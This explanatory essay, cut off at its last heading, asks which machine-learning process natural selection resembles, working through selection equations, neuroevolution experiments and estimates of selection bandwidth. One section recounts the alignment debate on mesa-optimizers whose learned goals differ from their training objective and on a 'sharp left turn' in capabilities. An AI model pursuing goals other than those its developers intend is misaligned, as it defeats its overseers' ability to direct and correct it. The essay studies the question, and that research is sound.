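# Which machine-learning process does natural selection correspond to?

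## What is being matched with what?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread through a population because their bearers leave more offspring. Gradient descent trains nearly all of today's AI systems by making a very large number of small corrections to a neural network. Nobody specifies how the finished product will work in either case, and natural selection produced at least one generally intelligent species. Writers on artificial intelligence therefore often cite human evolution as a precedent when predicting what goals trained models will have and how suddenly their abilities will grow.

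Whether evolution is a precedent for machine learning depends on which part of machine learning it resembles. Some writers compare it to the training of a single model, others to the search for a good way to train models, and a few to the whole research field. These comparisons support different predictions.

### Evolution

An organism's genome is its complete set of DNA. Parents pass copies of their DNA to their offspring, sometimes with errors, so a population contains many variants of the same genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. In one of Darwin's examples, long-legged wolves catch more prey, so more of them live to breed, and their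 cubs have long legs too.

The simplest mathematical case is a single gene with two variants, A and a, in a species whose members carry two copies of each gene. Call the present share of A in the population p and the share of a q. Let D, H and R stand for the fitness (roughly, the expected number of offspring) of organisms with two, one and no copies of A. The share of A in the next generation is then

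p′ = (Dp² + Hpq) / (Dp² + 2Hpq + Rq²)

Suppose A starts at 1 per cent and the three fitnesses are 1.10, 1.05 and 1. One generation of selection raises A's share to about 1.05 per cent. If the advantage lasts, A can keep spreading until every member of the population carries it, which biologists call fixation. Writers on AI who say that selection "optimizes" for something usually mean inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

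According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers use "natural selection" in a narrow and a wide sense. The narrow sense covers only the step in which some variants out-reproduce others. The wide sense covers the full cycle, including inheritance. When people compare natural selection with machine learning, they mean the full cycle.

A second, much faster process runs within each generation. Animals learn during their lives, but none of what they learn enters their genes. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes this process in an ordinary species. The members of each new generation together take billions of learning steps, but what they learned is lost when they die. The only thing that remains is a slight shift in the balance of traits across the species, because some animals left more offspring than others.

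Pope assumes two brain updates a second over a 20-year generation, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person for each step of selection. He calls the rate conservative, but it is a guess, and nobody has shown that a brain update and a step of selection are comparable units. Still, even a thousandfold error would leave the brain far ahead. Humans are unusual in passing on some of their learning through culture. Pope estimates that if only one part in 10,000 of that learning is passed on, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

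### Machine learning

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function scores the network's errors; for a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then shifts all the weights at once in the direction that lowers it:

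new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the list of those sensitivities, one per weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, developers estimate the gradient at each step from a random batch of data, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A training run usually starts from random weights and repeats the step many times. After training, the model can still adapt to the text it is given, for instance by picking up a pattern from a few examples. This is called in-context learning, and it changes no weights and lasts only while the model has that text.

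Before running gradient descent, developers have to choose an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and hyperparameters, which are settings such as model size and learning rate. They often cannot derive good values from theory, so they train a model with each of several options and keep what works. This process has two nested loops, an outer one that changes the learning procedure and an inner one that runs it. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* describes a small laboratory version, in which the initial weights of neural networks evolve under selection and each network's fitness is its performance after a period of learning. Both loops affect the weights there, because selection acts on the starting values and learning then changes them.

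The words "outer" and "inner" cause confusion in this literature because authors use them for different layers. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Byrnes (2021) considers an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. He calls gradient descent the outer algorithm and the game-playing model the inner one. For Pope, the outer process is a search over ways of learning, and gradient descent is the inner process.

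Both usages make sense, since machine learning has more layers than biology. Researchers improve methods, searches tune settings, gradient descent adjusts weights, and the trained model processes its input. Evolution is usually described as having two layers, selection and within-lifetime learning, so a mapping requires choosing which machine-learning layers to match with those two.

### The three mappings

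| In evolution | Training-run mapping | Outer-loop mapping | Research-field mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole process | One gradient-descent training run | A search over architectures and hyperparameters | The work of all AI developers over successive models |
| Genome | The model's weights | The architecture and training settings | The code, methods and know-how from which developers build models |
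| One generation | One update of the weights | One round of trial training runs | One model, up to its replacement by a successor |
| Lifetime | The model's processing of its input between updates, including in-context learning | One training run | The training and use of one model |
| Fitness | Low loss, or high reward, in training | The trained model's score on a test | Benchmark results, revenue, funding, imitation by rivals |
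| Selector | The gradient calculation | The program or engineer that keeps the best settings | Developers, customers and investors |

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* argues for the purest form of the first mapping. He holds that training is really evolution, and that the term "learning" should refer to the model's adaptation to its context. The mapping is imperfect because a population contains many competing organisms, while a training run usually updates one set of weights that competes with nothing. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* keeps the mapping but replaces natural selection with a breeder. A breeder has a purpose in choosing which dogs reproduce, as a developer does in choosing a loss function, whereas nature has none.

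Pope defends the second mapping as a description of evolution but denies that AI developers do anything much like it. In his account, evolution searched over learning processes, each of which started from scratch, ran for billions of steps and was lost at death. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from neuroscience. His 2021 table pairs the genome with the code repository for training an agent, within-lifetime learning with the training itself, and an adult's thought and action with the trained agent. The table has no row for evolution because engineers have taken over its role. In a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes adds a row for evolution and matches it with an automated search that researchers may have run for a handful of settings.

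Byrnes also defines the evolution analogy he rejects by three requirements. An automated search must find an inner algorithm, the search must do most of the design work, and the inner algorithm must be the intelligent system by itself, with the search switched off. Evolution meets all three. It meets the third because a person can work on a hard question without any further evolution. A hyperparameter search fails the second, because people wrote the algorithm that it adjusts. Human within-lifetime learning fails the third, because a brain keeps learning while it thinks. Byrnes drew these distinctions in 2021 to forecast how AGI would come about, but they can be useful even to someone who rejects the forecast.

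The research-field mapping comes up when someone asks Pope's question about the whole world rather than a single developer. Many companies start fresh training runs, and the methods that do well attract money and imitators, so the industry as a whole can behave somewhat like an evolutionary search even if no company runs one. The match is imperfect because engineers think about what to try next, while mutations arise without foresight.

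### How the comparison entered the alignment debate

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The standard form of the comparison with evolution in this field comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers the case where training produces a model that itself searches among possible plans or actions for those that score well on some objective. It calls the training procedure the base optimizer and the model a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training, and the difference may not show until circumstances change.

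Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an illustration. Most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics that selection has built in. Humans also pursue goals, but those goals seldom include spreading their own genes, so some people decide to have no children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that they do not expect the example to "live up to intense scrutiny" and offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. The comparison was already in use, since discussions about humans and evolution had produced "optimization daemons", an earlier term for the same worry that they hoped to replace.

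Two posts from June 2022 relied more heavily on the analogy. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and it treats human evolution as the only observed case of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence. Ten days later, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* made apes and inclusive genetic fitness its "central analogy". Apes ate and mated because of hunger and pleasure. Their descendants became able to reason about fitness but did not start to pursue it, and they invented condoms.

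The argument is that natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness for a very long time, yet produced minds that want other things, so gradient descent, which favours only low loss, may do the same. On this view, nobody will notice the mismatch while the systems' abilities are modest, but it will show once those abilities reach far beyond the training conditions, as it did in humans with contraception. Soares predicts that abilities will widen abruptly and that alignment will not keep pace, which he calls the sharp left turn. Pope and others dispute both predictions.

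Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than natural selection. He answered that people who raise it give great weight to other data and little to the one case that features the phenomenon in question. His complaint is fair only if training a model is another case of the same phenomenon, and anyone choosing a mapping has to decide whether it is.

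### Four tests

Evolution and AI can be similar at three levels: the outer algorithm that searches, the inner algorithm it finds, and the effects of the two together, such as humanity's sudden lead over other animals. The argument is meant to predict the effects for AI, so they cannot also be evidence for it. The evidence has to come from similarities in the algorithms and in how the outer one shapes the inner one. To test for these similarities, we can compare four things: what the process changes, how it computes the change, how much information passes in each step, and what carries over from one round to the next.

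Selection changes the genome, which affects behaviour only through a body that grows and a brain that learns. Gradient descent changes the weights, which produce the model's output directly. A search over settings affects output indirectly, as selection affects behaviour, but it changes far less. It adjusts a few settings of a system that people designed, whereas evolution built the whole body and brain.

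The second test is whether a process works by trial or by calculation. In natural selection, variants live and the ones that reproduce leave more copies. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight without trying out the alternatives. A search over settings also uses trial and error. Researchers use both trial and calculation, and they also reason about why a method works.

The third test counts bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Selection bandwidth is the number of bits per generation that selection can add to a population's genomes. A gradient seems to supply far more, since it gives a number for every weight, but many of those numbers may be noise or redundant.

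A training run carries its weights from each update to the next, as a lineage carries its genome, while in-context learning disappears, as an animal's learning does at death. The training-run mapping therefore matches evolution in what survives and what is lost, but not in proportion, because far fewer than a billion steps of learning take place between one weight update and the next. In a search over settings, the trained weights of a discarded trial are lost and only its score carries over to the next round, which is close to Pope's picture of animal generations. The research field keeps code, data, papers and experienced people, which together look more like human culture than like a genome.

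A mapping can pass one of these tests and fail another, even by its defenders' own account. *Genes did misalignment first* credits Oly Sourbut with conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent, and Buckman likewise holds that, given a handful of assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. If so, the training-run mapping passes the second test at least in part. But Buckman adds that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, reaches the same update vastly more efficiently, and a difference that large could still make the mapping fail the third test.

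## Is natural selection a form of gradient descent?

Natural selection can move in the same direction as gradient descent, even though it works by trial rather than calculation. If heritable differences are small and a few other conditions hold, the average change that selection makes to a population is in the direction that increases fitness most steeply, much as a gradient step is in the direction that reduces loss most steeply. This result is the mathematical case for the training-run mapping. It comes from equations that biologists have used for decades, and since 2021 several authors have applied it to neural networks.

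### Selection as reweighting

Suppose a population contains several types of organism. Let pᵢ be the present share of type i, wᵢ its fitness, and w̄ the average fitness of the whole population. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the share of type i in the next generation is

pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ / w̄

Biologists call this the replicator equation, and the single-gene formula in the previous section is one case of it. If three types start with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and have fitnesses of 1, 2 and 1, the average fitness is 1.3 and the new shares are about 38, 46 and 15 per cent.

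Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence, has the same form. A person starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how probable that hypothesis made the evidence, and divides by the average so that the results add up to one. Someone who starts with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent for three hypotheses, then sees evidence twice as likely under the second as under the others, would also end with about 38, 46 and 15 per cent. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025) uses this identity in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* to apply general results about selection to Bayesian updating.

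The identity is exact but easy to satisfy. For example, the shares of a saver's wealth in accounts with different interest rates change by the same formula. Reweighting also never produces anything new. A type with no members stays at zero, as does a hypothesis with zero prior probability. New types come from mutation, so any comparison with gradient descent has to include mutation.

### From shares to slopes

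Gradient descent changes numbers rather than shares, so the comparison needs a formula for how selection changes the average of some measurable trait. The Price equation supplies one:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an organism's value for the trait, z̄ is the population average, and Δ means "change in". Fitness w is scaled so that its average is 1. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when organisms with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. It is zero if the trait passes on unchanged.

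Suppose that a quarter of Darwin's wolves have legs 60 cm long, half have legs of 65 cm and a quarter have legs of 70 cm, with relative fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 1.1. If cubs inherit leg length exactly, the average rises from 65 to 65.25 cm in one generation. That increase of 0.25 is the covariance between fitness and leg length. It equals the slope of fitness against leg length (0.02 per centimetre) multiplied by the variance in leg length (12.5 square centimetres). If all the wolves had legs of the same length, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the average, however useful longer legs might be.

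The biologist Russell Lande extended this product to many traits at once. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, writes Lande's equation as

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Now z̄ is a list of average traits and W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The gradient ∇ ln W̄ lists how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each average trait. G is a table of the heritable variances and covariances of the traits. The slope in the wolf example equals this gradient if the traits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

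Gradient descent updates a network's weights by subtracting the learning rate times the gradient of the loss. If the loss is −ln W̄, this is the same as the rule for selection, except that G replaces the learning rate. Because G is a table rather than a single number, selection on one trait can also change another. Suppose long-legged wolves also tend to be heavier, with a covariance of 5 (in centimetres times kilograms), and body weight does not itself affect fitness. Selection for long legs then raises average body weight by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 kg per generation. Mean fitness still rises, but the population does not move in the direction of steepest increase.

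Some machine-learning optimizers also rescale or mix directions, so the angle alone does not distinguish selection from gradient methods. But developers choose how their optimizer does this, whereas G is a property of the population that selection and mutation keep changing. The slope also differs a little, because mean fitness averages over all the variation in the population, which smooths out small bumps in the landscape, while a gradient step uses the slope at one exact setting of the weights.

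### A proof with two offspring

Lande's equation is about traits such as leg length, but the training-run mapping is about genomes. *Genes did misalignment first* credits Oly Sourbut with conditions for equivalence that apply directly to the genome. In the simplest model, a parent has two offspring that differ by a small mutation, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent.

Let the genome be a single number x and let fitness be −x², so that the best possible genome is 0. A parent at x = 1 has offspring at 1.1 and 0.9, whose fitnesses are −1.21 and −0.81. Suppose a logistic curve gives the odds: an offspring with a fitness advantage of d wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The advantage here is 0.40, so the offspring at 0.9 wins with a probability of about 0.599. The expected step is

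0.599 × (−0.1) + 0.401 × (+0.1) ≈ −0.02

The gradient formula gives the same answer. The slope of −x² at x = 1 is −2. For mutations of size m, the expected step is approximately m² times the slope, which here is 0.1² × (−2) = −0.02, so m² acts as the learning rate. The slope affects the step only by changing the odds of winning, and nothing in the process calculates it.

When a genome has many numbers and mutations are equally likely in every direction, each mutation that goes partly uphill and partly sideways has an equally likely mirror image, which goes just as far uphill but sideways the other way. If mutations are tiny, the two have the same chance of being selected, so on average the sideways parts cancel and only the uphill part is left.

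The proof assumes a fixed relation between genome and fitness, a genome that is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, and infinitesimal mutations with no preferred direction. It also assumes a population of one or two and no gene mixing between lineages. Real organisms meet none of these conditions fully, but some are easy to relax. A large population behaves like the single parent if every mutation either reaches fixation or dies out before the next one arises. If mutations are more likely in certain directions, the average step shifts towards them, and selection becomes a biased form of gradient ascent.

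The comparison with gradient descent is harder to maintain without a fixed relation between genome and fitness. The value of a trait often depends on how common it is. For instance, parents who produce the scarcer sex have an advantage. Selection then maintains a mixture instead of moving the population towards a fitness peak. Self-play, in which an AI system trains against copies of itself, matches this situation more closely than ordinary SGD does.

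### Neural networks trained by mutation

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for neural networks and tested it in simulations. Their program adds to each weight a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes it less likely to keep such changes. For very small σ, the weights move on average as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If β is infinite, the program rejects every change that raises the loss. The weights still follow the gradient downhill on average, but their average speed no longer depends on its steepness.

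In one test, a network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine wave. The weights averaged over 1,000 mutation runs closely followed those of the gradient-descent run, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a deeper network with 7,489 weights and biases, the average of 100 mutation runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. The match got worse as the mutations got larger.

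Single runs followed gradient descent much less closely than these averages did. The formulas imply that, in the larger network, the random part of a mutation step is typically about 150 times as long as the part along the gradient. The network still learns because the useful parts add up over many steps while the random parts mostly cancel. In another test, with a finite β, individual runs looked little like the gradient-descent path, although their average matched it. The method also takes a lot of computation. Each mutation step in the larger network corresponded to a tenth of a gradient step, so averaging over 100 runs took about 1,000 trials to reproduce each gradient step.

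These experiments remove one objection to matching natural selection with a training run, which is that a training run has no population of competitors. Whitelam and colleagues point out that their result doesn't require a population either, since it holds for a single network whose mutations are accepted or rejected.

Their acceptance rule comes from physics, and β is the inverse of a temperature. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, started instead from a model in population genetics, the mutational landscape model of Gillespie and Orr. Their version assumes that each organism carries one copy of each gene, that selection is strong, and that mutations are rare enough for each to spread before the next appears. The matching algorithm tries random changes to a network and keeps the best one. As the number of changes tried grows towards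 infinity, its average update converges to the SGD step for the same batch of data, provided the loss surface is smooth and the steps are very small.

The theorem is little help with a realistic number of candidates. Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that in more than 100 dimensions, random sampling has practically no chance of finding a direction within 30 degrees of the gradient. Yet they trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with only 20 candidates per step, and it passed 60 per cent accuracy after 800 steps. That is far better than guessing among ten digits, but well below what gradient descent routinely achieves on the same images.

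Their explanation is that SGD itself does not keep to one direction. When they computed SGD steps from different batches of four images, the angle between two steps was most often about 80 degrees. A large network seems to have many directions that improve it, and a random search needs to find only one. This is plausible, but it makes the experiment poor evidence that selection follows the gradient closely. The random changes that helped were no better aligned with one another than any two random changes.

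Another of their findings supports the mapping better. About half of random weight changes improved an untrained network, while all of them harmed a fully trained one. When the researchers added new digits to a trained network's task, the mix of helpful and harmful changes resembled what Orr's model predicts for a well-adapted species whose environment has just changed.

### Noise and step size

Two procedures can make the same change on average and still behave differently. The randomness in SGD comes from the choice of data, so its random changes to different weights can be correlated. If every training example pushes two weights either both up or both down, and these pushes cancel over the whole dataset, SGD will always move the two weights together. In the two-offspring model, a mutation that raises one and lowers the other is just as likely as a mutation that raises both, and neither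 has an advantage, so the two weights drift independently.

Step size is a further problem. In plain SGD, the step is proportional to the gradient. Under selection, it also depends on how differences in fitness translate into chances of winning, and the proof requires only that a fitter offspring is at least as likely to win. Suppose the parent in the worked example is at x = 10, with offspring at 10.1 and 9.9. The gradient formula gives a step of −0.2, but the expected step is about −0.096 and can never be larger than the mutation, which is 0.1. Smaller mutations would restore the match under the logistic rule, but not if the fitter offspring always won, because the expected step would then be the same on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

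A defender of the equivalence can reply that real training departs from the textbook rule too. Developers change the learning rate during a run. Adam, perhaps the most common optimizer in deep learning, rescales the step for each weight and adds momentum, a running average of past gradients that keeps the weights moving in their previous direction. If these count as gradient methods, selection could reasonably count as one too. Changing environments could also give selection the kind of structured noise that SGD gets from its batches.

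Whether this reply succeeds depends on what someone wants to predict. The differences between optimizers may not matter to the broad claim that a process which favours some result need not produce a mind that wants that result. They could matter a great deal to claims about how fast a system learns or which solution it finds, and developers keep designing new optimizers because existing ones differ in these ways. The category may also be too wide to mean much, because any search that takes tiny steps and has no preferred direction must move along the gradient on average, since nothing else in the problem distinguishes one direction from another.

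Frank gives the whole family a single formula, the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The change in the parameters is Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where f is a force (usually the slope of performance), M is a metric that rescales each direction, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. For natural selection, M is the table of variances and covariances in Lande's equation. For simple gradient descent, M is just the learning rate. Adam has an adaptive metric and a momentum term.

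The formula is useful for comparing algorithms, but it is weak evidence for the training-run mapping. Frank derives it by rearranging the Price equation, which is true of any changing average, and calls it "simply a notational partition of change". The formula also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, so the fact that it fits both selection and SGD does not show that the two are especially alike.

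Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, makes a similar complaint about Frank's law and tries to work out which optimizers an evolving population could actually carry out. His organisms reproduce asexually, their genomes are lists of continuous numbers, and their fitness does not depend on how common they are. He follows one small group of similar organisms through the generations, repeatedly picking a random subgroup so that the group stays small. If φ is the group's average genome, then

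φ′ = φ + V ∇ ln F + ξ

F is the fitness of a genome, V is the group's genetic variance, which corresponds to the learning rate, and ξ is the random drift that comes from picking a subgroup. Conditions can differ between generations, as they would if one generation of birds hatched in a desert and the next in a swamp. These differences correspond to SGD's random batches.

Grimmer thus accounts for both noise and step size, but under a constraint that links them. To leading order, the variance of the drift must equal the variance that mutation adds minus any increase in V. Lowering the learning rate therefore requires extra noise. If mutation adds 0.0001 and V falls from 0.010 to 0.009, the drift must have a variance of 0.0011. Developers who lower the learning rate in an ordinary training run don't add this noise, so the run does not strictly fit Grimmer's model.

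Adam needs a larger change to match natural selection. Its momentum can keep moving the weights when the current gradient is zero, whereas a lineage on a flat stretch of the fitness landscape moves only by drift. In Grimmer's modified version, past gradients increase the group's variance in the direction of earlier progress, which can amplify current selection but not replace it. Grimmer tested this version on a standard two-parameter problem, a narrow curving ridge. It succeeded, as did Adam, while plain noisy gradient ascent mostly wandered. The problem is too small to show whether the modified version could train a large network.

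The choice of group is also Grimmer's, not a feature of the population. Someone could follow single individuals instead. V would then be zero, every lineage would be an unguided random walk, and selection would appear only in the number of descendants each lineage left. Grimmer accepts this as an equally faithful description of the same population. Gradient ascent is therefore one correct description of what the population does, but there are others in which lineages climb only by luck.

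### Sex and the letters of DNA

The results differ in how much biology they leave out.

| Result | Reproduction | What changes | When the match holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lande's equation | Sexual or asexual | Average traits | Traits follow a bell curve |
| Two-offspring proof | Asexual, with an extension to free mixing of genes | A continuous genome | Infinitesimal mutations, fixed fitness function |
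| Whitelam and colleagues | None: one network keeps or rejects mutations | Network weights | Infinitesimal mutations |
| Kucharavy and colleagues | One copy of each gene, no mixing | Network weights | Tiny steps, unlimited candidates |
| Grimmer | Asexual | A continuous genome | Small group, fitness independent of frequency |

The comparison with gradient descent is easier for asexual organisms because they pass on their whole genome almost intact, much as weights carry over between updates. Humans, whose evolution is the precedent at issue, reproduce sexually. A child receives half of each parent's genes, so a variant that is useful only alongside another is often separated from it.

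The two-offspring proof extends to sexual populations if genes mix freely throughout the population and each mutation has a tiny effect. Each mutation then spreads or disappears according to its own effect, regardless of which others accompany it. Selection can therefore act on many mutations at once, much as a gradient step adjusts many weights. The extension doesn't cover the splitting of one species into two. It also doesn't cover strong interactions between new mutations, which is where sex would cause the most trouble for the proof.

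Even without sex, fitness has no slope across genomes in the ordinary sense, because DNA has four letters and nothing halfway between them. Grimmer replies that evolution can occur in any medium with inheritance, variation and differential reproduction, and that geneticists who study measurable traits have always used continuous mathematics. That mathematics works well for a trait like leg length, which many genes affect slightly. But the gradient is then over traits, whereas the training-run mapping pairs the weights with the genome.

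Kucharavy and colleagues rely instead on Gillespie and Orr, who showed that a search through strings of letters follows the same statistics as a search through continuous space, provided it starts from a genome that is already very good. Most living species are in that position when their environment changes. In machine learning, the closest parallel is the end of training or adapting a finished model to a new task. The result does not strictly cover a training run that starts from random weights.

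### What the parameters stand for

All these theorems concern a list of numbers and a score that depends on them. The algebra is the same whether the numbers are leg lengths, the strengths of connections in a brain, or settings that govern how the brain learns.

A developer searching for a good learning rate might train one network with a rate slightly above her current value and another with a rate slightly below it. She keeps one of the two rates, with odds that depend on the networks' final test scores, and repeats the process. By the two-offspring argument, her learning rate will on average move up the slope of the test score. Her search is gradient ascent in the same sense that natural selection is, but it belongs to the outer-loop mapping because every trial contains a complete training run.

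The mathematics therefore supports the claim that selection tends to climb a gradient in whatever organisms inherit. Mapping selection onto a training run also requires assuming that what they inherit is like the weights of a trained network. But an animal's genes act partly through what it learns, so the gradient that selection climbs depends on the results of all that learning, whereas the gradient in a training run depends on what the model does with its current weights.

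## How much information can selection add to a genome in one generation?

The results on gradient ascent concern the direction in which selection moves a population, but people who object to the comparison with gradient descent often argue that each step of selection carries very little information. Since 1961, several authors have tried to calculate this selection bandwidth, and their estimates range from about one bit per generation to tens of thousands. Much of the disagreement is about sexual reproduction, and some is about what counts as a bit.

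### Counting bits in DNA

Specifying one of DNA's four letters takes two bits. A single copy of the human genome has about 3 billion letters, so its raw capacity is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. But a random string of the same length has the same capacity, so this number doesn't measure what selection has achieved.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, separate the two by imagining that evolution runs many times under identical conditions. If selection insists on particular letters at n positions, every run ends with those letters, and selection has supplied 2n bits. Where selection has no effect, the runs end with different letters. Selection can also favour a letter without guaranteeing it, so the general measure compares probabilities:

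D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

Here ψ is the probability of each possible genome with selection, φ is its probability without selection, and the sum covers all genomes. Suppose a position has two possible letters that would be equally likely without selection. If selection makes one of them certain, D is 1 bit. If selection only raises its probability to 75 per cent, D is about 0.19 bits. A thousand independent positions at 75 per cent hold about 190 bits in total, although none of them reliably has the favoured letter.

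### The price of a new variant

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated what a population pays to replace one gene variant with a better one. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post that collects results of this kind, gives a short derivation. Suppose that organisms carry one copy of each gene, that carriers of the better variant have fitness 1 + s, and that the rest have fitness 1. When the variant's share is p, the population's average fitness falls short of the best possible by about s(1 − p). Meanwhile selection raises p by about sp(1 − p) per generation. The shortfall for each unit of progress is therefore

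s(1 − p) / [sp(1 − p)] = 1/p

and adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives

total cost = −ln p₀

The advantage s has cancelled out. A large advantage makes the shortfall bigger in each generation, but the variant spreads in proportionately fewer generations.

A new variant in a population of 10,000 diploid animals, which carry two copies of each gene, starts as one of 20,000 copies, so p₀ is 1/20,000 and −ln p₀ is 9.9. The variant takes roughly 2,000 generations to spread through almost the whole population if each copy raises fitness by 1 per cent, and about 200 if each copy raises it by 10 per cent. Diploidy multiplies the cost of selection by a constant (two if both copies contribute equally), but the cost still does not depend on the fitness advantage, s.

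According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011), the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Haldane's cost equals the information gained by fixing the variant. In the example, that is log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3 bits, which is also the number of times the variant's share must double to get from one copy to all of them.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, point out that a position with only two possible variants can hold at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Yet Kimura's measure grows without limit as the starting share shrinks. In a population of 10 million animals, the same change to the same position would count as 24 bits.

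One or two bits is the right count for the information that selection has stored in DNA through this change. The 14.3 bits measure how unlikely this one copy was to take over by luck, which would happen once in 20,000 tries. Most of that improbability arises because nearly all new mutations disappear, and none of it is stored in the finished genome.

### One bit or thousands?

To derive Kimura's limit, suppose a population doubles each generation through reproduction, and half its members then die without breeding. Even if all those that die lack the better variant, the variant's share can at most double, which is a gain of one bit. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky adopts this limit of 1 bit per generation for mammalian gene pools.

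Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 and restated it more recently. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, counts information in observable traits instead of DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains a bit if selection halves the spread of body weights. With N offspring per pair, of which two survive to replace their parents, his limit is

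log₂(N/2) bits per generation

Selection can add at most 1 bit per generation if each pair has four offspring, and 2 bits if each has eight. Worden argues that this limit applies with or without sexual reproduction, though he concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous. The limit is a long-run average, so evolution can exceed it for short periods. For example, if a single gene had switched off the eyes of moles while leaving the instructions for eyes intact, their descendants could recover a complex organ within a few generations.

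The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and an organism's fitness is its number of good positions. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives. If G is 10,000 and the positions start at random, the average organism has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50 (half the square root of G). Removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good positions.

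If the survivors reproduce sexually and mate at random, their offspring inherit new mixtures of good and bad positions. This restores most of the variation, so selection can add nearly as much information in the following generation. MacKay concluded that a sexual population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation. Without this mixing, called recombination, offspring are copies of their parents apart from new mutations, and the gain falls to about 1 bit per generation.

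### Does fitness add up?

Worden calls MacKay's additive model of fitness absurd. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and nobody can predict its folding by adding up contributions from its letters. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, so fitness should be at least a product of many terms, not a sum.

It makes little difference whether fitness is a product of terms or a sum. The organisms with the highest product also have the highest sum of logarithms, so removing the worse half removes the same organisms under either rule. The rule changes the result only if some term is close to zero, or if the value of one gene's variant depends on which variants the other genes have.

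Such interactions are common and can be severe. Peck and Waxman discuss a standard model that lets researchers vary them. In a genome of 5 million positions without interactions, a population that starts from a random sequence reaches the best possible genome after changing about three-quarters of the letters. If every position interacts with every other, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would be harmful.

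Real genomes lie between these extremes. MacKay assumed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to an existing genome. Hledík and colleagues note that genome-wide association studies, which look for statistical links between DNA variants and traits, often find many variants with small effects. This supports MacKay's assumption for traits like height, but it is much weaker evidence about how a new protein or organ evolves.

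Worden also offers a counterexample in which a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. A stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations and the rate is only 0.03 bits per generation. The arithmetic is reasonable for one organ whose stages must come in order, but the same population can improve its immune system, digestion and camouflage at the same time. Recombination helps by bringing together improvements that arose in different animals, which is where MacKay's extra bits come from.

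Worden's best objection is that MacKay's model overstates the supply of good variants by assuming that the good variant starts out common at every position. In a real population, most positions do not vary at any given time, and a useful mutation may take many generations to appear. The number under the square root should therefore be the number of useful positions that currently vary, which is far smaller than the number of positions in the genome. This makes a rate of tens of thousands of bits per generation implausible for a real species, but it does not restore the one-bit limit. De Vladar and Barton report the same contrast between sexual and asexual populations under this kind of culling, and add that Haldane's cost no longer equals the information gained when there is recombination.

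MacKay's rate of √G bits per generation also cannot last, because it would fill the genome after √G generations. In the model, progress slows before that, as good variants take over and leave less variation for selection to work on. The √G rate applies to a burst of adaptation in a population with plenty of useful variation.

### Selection as a noisy channel

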